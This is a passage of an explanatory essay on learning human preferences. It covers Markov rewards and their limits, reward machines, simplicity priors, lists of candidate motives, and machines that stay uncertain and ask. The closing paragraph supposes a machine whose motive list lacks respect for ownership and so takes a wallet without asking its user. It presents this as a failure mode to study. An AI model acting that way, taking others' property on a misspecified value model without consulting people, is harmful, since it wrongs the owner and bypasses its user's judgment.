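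The learner also needs correct information about what the options were. If it assumes there were two apples when there was only one, it may infer that the guest dislikes apples. Skalse and Abate cite Freedman and colleagues (2020), who showed that mistakes about the available options can sometimes be catastrophic for a learner's inferences.

### Ninety-five trillion histories

If a utility function can assign any value to any history, evidence about one history implies nothing about another. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who buys ten apples and then two oranges. The person may like apples more, but the purchases fit equally well with a utility function that assigns 1 to exactly that sequence and 0 to every other. That function gives no indication of what the person will want tomorrow.

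The number of possible histories grows quickly with their length. If Ana has five possible actions at each of 20 steps, there are 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, sequences of actions, and one more step raises this to about 477 trillion. Even if a learner knew the exact values of a million sequences, the others could still have any values. By comparison, a Markov reward for ten states and five actions consists of only 50 numbers, and the same numbers apply whenever Ana returns to a state. Whole histories never repeat in this way, because if Ana finds ten dollars twice, her history the second time includes the first find.

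Storing people's comparisons of histories directly wouldn't solve the problem. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that such a list would be enormous and give little or no guidance in new situations.

### What Markov rewards leave out

Markov rewards are easier to learn because they can't express every preference. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney et al., 2021) describes an agent on a grid that should always move in the same direction, but may do so in any of the four directions. If the state is only the agent's position, no Markov reward makes these four ways of moving better than all the others.

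Taking turns causes the same difficulty. Suppose Ana has one concert ticket to give away in each of two weeks, and she wants Ben and Carla to get one each. Let x be the extra reward for choosing Ben over Carla in the first week, and y the extra reward in the second. Giving Ben one ticket must yield more reward than giving him none, whichever week he gets it, so x and y must both be positive. But then giving him both tickets yields more reward than giving him one, even though Ana prefers an even split.

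Abel and colleagues tested how often Markov rewards fail to express a set of acceptable behaviors by generating random sets in small environments. In nearly every setting they tried, Markov rewards could express some of the sets but not all. They also found an efficient algorithm that either constructs a suitable reward or shows that none exists. However, some tasks have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both.

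*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) examines three more kinds of goals: multi-objective goals, risk-sensitive goals, and modal goals, which depend on what could have happened as well as on what did. The ultimatum responders who cared what else the proposer could have offered had something like a modal goal.

Bowling and colleagues show exactly what a Markov reward requires. If preferences over histories satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, one can always define a reward for each step as the change in utility that the step brings. But calculating it may require a complete memory of the past. For the reward to depend only on the latest step, preferences must satisfy one more axiom. In terms of utility, it says that for any event t and any two futures A and B,

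u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t)·[u(A) − u(B)]

where γ(t) is between 0 and 1. An event may shrink the difference between two futures, but it may not reverse it.

A promise can reverse which option a person prefers. Suppose that keeping ten dollars is worth 10 to Ana and giving Ben half is worth 5. If she has promised him half, breaking her word lowers the value of keeping everything by 6, to 4, while giving him half is still worth 5. The promise changes the difference from 5 to −1, so γ, the factor that multiplies the original difference, would have to be −0.2.

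### Choosing what to remember

A designer can fix this by adding a yes-or-no entry to the state that records whether Ana owes Ben money. Keeping ten dollars while owing half then has a different reward from keeping ten dollars while owing nothing. The running totals that Hughes and colleagues gave their agents served the same purpose. One yes-or-no entry doubles the number of states, so the 50 rewards become 100. Thirty such entries would multiply the number of states by about a billion.

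A reward machine is a more compact kind of memory. It has a few stages, each with its own reward function, and rules for which events lead from one stage to another. Two stages are enough for Ana's promise. Promising moves her from "owes nothing" to "owes Ben", and paying him moves her back. Keeping all the money lowers her reward by 6 only in the "owes Ben" stage.

Temporal logic describes such patterns with formulas that use terms like "always", "eventually" and "until". Ana's rule might be "always, if Ana makes a promise, she eventually pays". Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend both approaches for preferences that extend over time, and say that with suitable structure, machines can learn them effectively from human behavior.

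Learning the rules for moving between stages can take far fewer answers than ranking whole histories. With four stages and ten kinds of events, there are 4⁴⁰ possible sets of rules, or about 10²⁴, and 80 ideal yes-or-no answers would be enough to identify one of them. Ranking 95 trillion histories from best to worst would take at least 4.3 quadrillion such answers.

The designer has to decide which events to include. Suppose the list of events has promises and payments but no way for Ben to release Ana from a promise to pay him. If he tells her to forget about the money and she keeps it, the learner can't distinguish this from breaking her word. Whether Ben can release her is a moral question about who controls the promise, and the designer has answered it by leaving out that event.

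### Starting with simple motives

Defenders of preference learning can reply that a learner doesn't have to treat every possible utility function as equally likely. It can give simpler ones a higher starting probability, for example by halving the probability for each extra bit needed to write the function down.

This works well against a utility function that assigns 1 to whatever happened. With five options at each step, specifying a sequence of 20 actions takes about 46 binary digits, and a sequence of a thousand takes about 2,300. The rule "Keep your promises" is the same length however long the history is, so if Ana generally keeps her promises, the rule becomes a better explanation as evidence accumulates.

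Favoring simple explanations doesn't rule out every strange one, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed with their reversed planner, and it can also lead the learner to the wrong rule. Most people think that promises made under threat don't bind, but if Ana has never made one, the learner will choose the shorter rule without the exception. A rule's length also depends on the language used to describe it. If that language has a word for money but none for promises, selfishness will have a shorter description than keeping one's word. By choosing the language, the designer makes an assumption about what people are likely to value.

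Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest favoring explanations in which people make rational use of limited time and attention. This counts against utility functions that nobody could realistically apply, and it gives more weight to decisions that people make after longer thought. That seems sensible when Ana is choosing a mortgage. But suppose she shares her winnings when she acts quickly and keeps them when she has time to think. The learner will tend to infer that she is selfish, because it treats her slower choices as better evidence of her values. A friend might disagree, and say that her first impulse shows what she values and that the extra time only lets her make excuses.

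### A short list of motives

Experimental economists usually consider only a few motives, which lets them learn a lot from modest amounts of data, as Bruhin and colleagues did with 117 choices per student.

The list of motives contains moral assumptions, though. If it includes a dislike of unequal payoffs but no concern for effort, the learner may wrongly conclude that Ana is selfish when she takes a larger share for doing more of the work. It would also be a mistake to leave out envy because it seems unworthy of satisfying. A machine that can't recognize Ana's envy will misinterpret her choices, even if it has good reasons not to act on that envy.

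An imperfect list may still be useful. Skalse and Abate cite a 2021 study by Chan and colleagues on a related problem, wrong assumptions about how people make decisions. These assumptions could cause large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the assumptions improved.

### Asking the right questions

Well-chosen questions can quickly narrow a list of possible motives. If there are a thousand motives and each yes-or-no answer eliminates half of those remaining, ten questions are enough to identify the right one.

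Suppose the learner must infer why Ana keeps a promise to pay Ben. It could ask her whether she should pay if he has forgotten the promise, and whether she should pay if he tells her not to. If she cares only about her reputation with Ben, she may say no to both. If she thinks he has a claim to the money that he can waive, she will say yes to the first and no to the second. If she values keeping her word for its own sake, she may say yes to both.

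Ana's answers have no consequences for her, so they may not match what she would do. The questions also have to leave things out. If Ben got the promise by threatening her and the question doesn't mention this, the learner will treat the threat as irrelevant. Comparing options two at a time can also mislead the learner. Suppose Ana accepts any option worth at least 80 percent of the best one available. She would accept an option worth 80 when the best is worth 100, but not when she could have one worth 120.

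### Machines that stay uncertain

Russell's machine can assign probabilities to several possible motives rather than settle on one, and ask Ana what she wants when the best action depends on which one she has.

Suppose the machine is holding Ana's ten dollars and assigns a 60 percent probability to her being averse to inequity. If she is, keeping the money is worth 4 to her and giving half is worth 5. Otherwise she is selfish, and the values are 10 and 5. On average, keeping the money is worth 6.4 and giving half is worth 5. If the machine asks her first, it can choose the better option in either case, for an average of 7. It should therefore ask unless the interruption would reduce the value to Ana by more than 0.6.

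This can prevent many mistakes without identifying her motive. But the calculation assumes a common scale for the two motives. Suppose the values for the inequity-averse Ana should be five times as large, 20 and 25, and her rationality parameter k one fifth as large. Her choices would look the same, but keeping the money would be worth 16 on average and giving half would be worth 17. If the machine couldn't ask, it would give half the money away instead of keeping it all.

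The machine also has to identify whose permission it needs. If half the money is Ben's by right, Ana's permission alone doesn't justify keeping it. A designer who makes the machine defer only to Ana has assumed the decision is hers.

### A motive that isn't on the list

Staying uncertain doesn't help if the true motive has a starting probability of zero, because no evidence can raise it.

Suppose Ana is selfish except that she keeps most of her promises. She finds ten dollars a hundred times, half of them after promising Ben a share. She gives him five dollars 37 times, always after a promise. The learner's only hypotheses are plain selfishness, which predicts about one gift, and inequity aversion with a β of 0.6, which predicts about 73. If it starts with even odds, it ends up favoring inequity aversion, a motive Ana doesn't have, by more than 10³⁹ to one.

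The learner could detect the problem by comparing the 73 gifts it expected with the 37 it saw. It could also include a "something else" candidate that treats every choice as a coin flip. Even if this candidate starts with a probability of one in a thousand, it ends up more than a hundred million times as probable as inequity aversion. That is a good reason for the learner to stop and ask, but it doesn't show what Ana cares about.

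A person could tell the machine that she had made a promise, which would help if the machine has the concept of a promise. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that language models could supply the approximate meanings of many moral concepts to more structured models of human decisions. A learner with these concepts would be much less likely to lack the one it needs, but it would also inherit human writing's assumptions about what counts as a promise or a fair share.

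These checks can't detect a missing motive that has never made a difference to the data. Of the five motives in the café, only respect for the owner's right still favored leaving the wallet when nobody could find out, the owner was rich and insured, and taking it would prevent five thefts. A machine without that motive on its list would find no disagreement among the other four and no failed predictions in Ana's past, so it would take the wallet without asking her.
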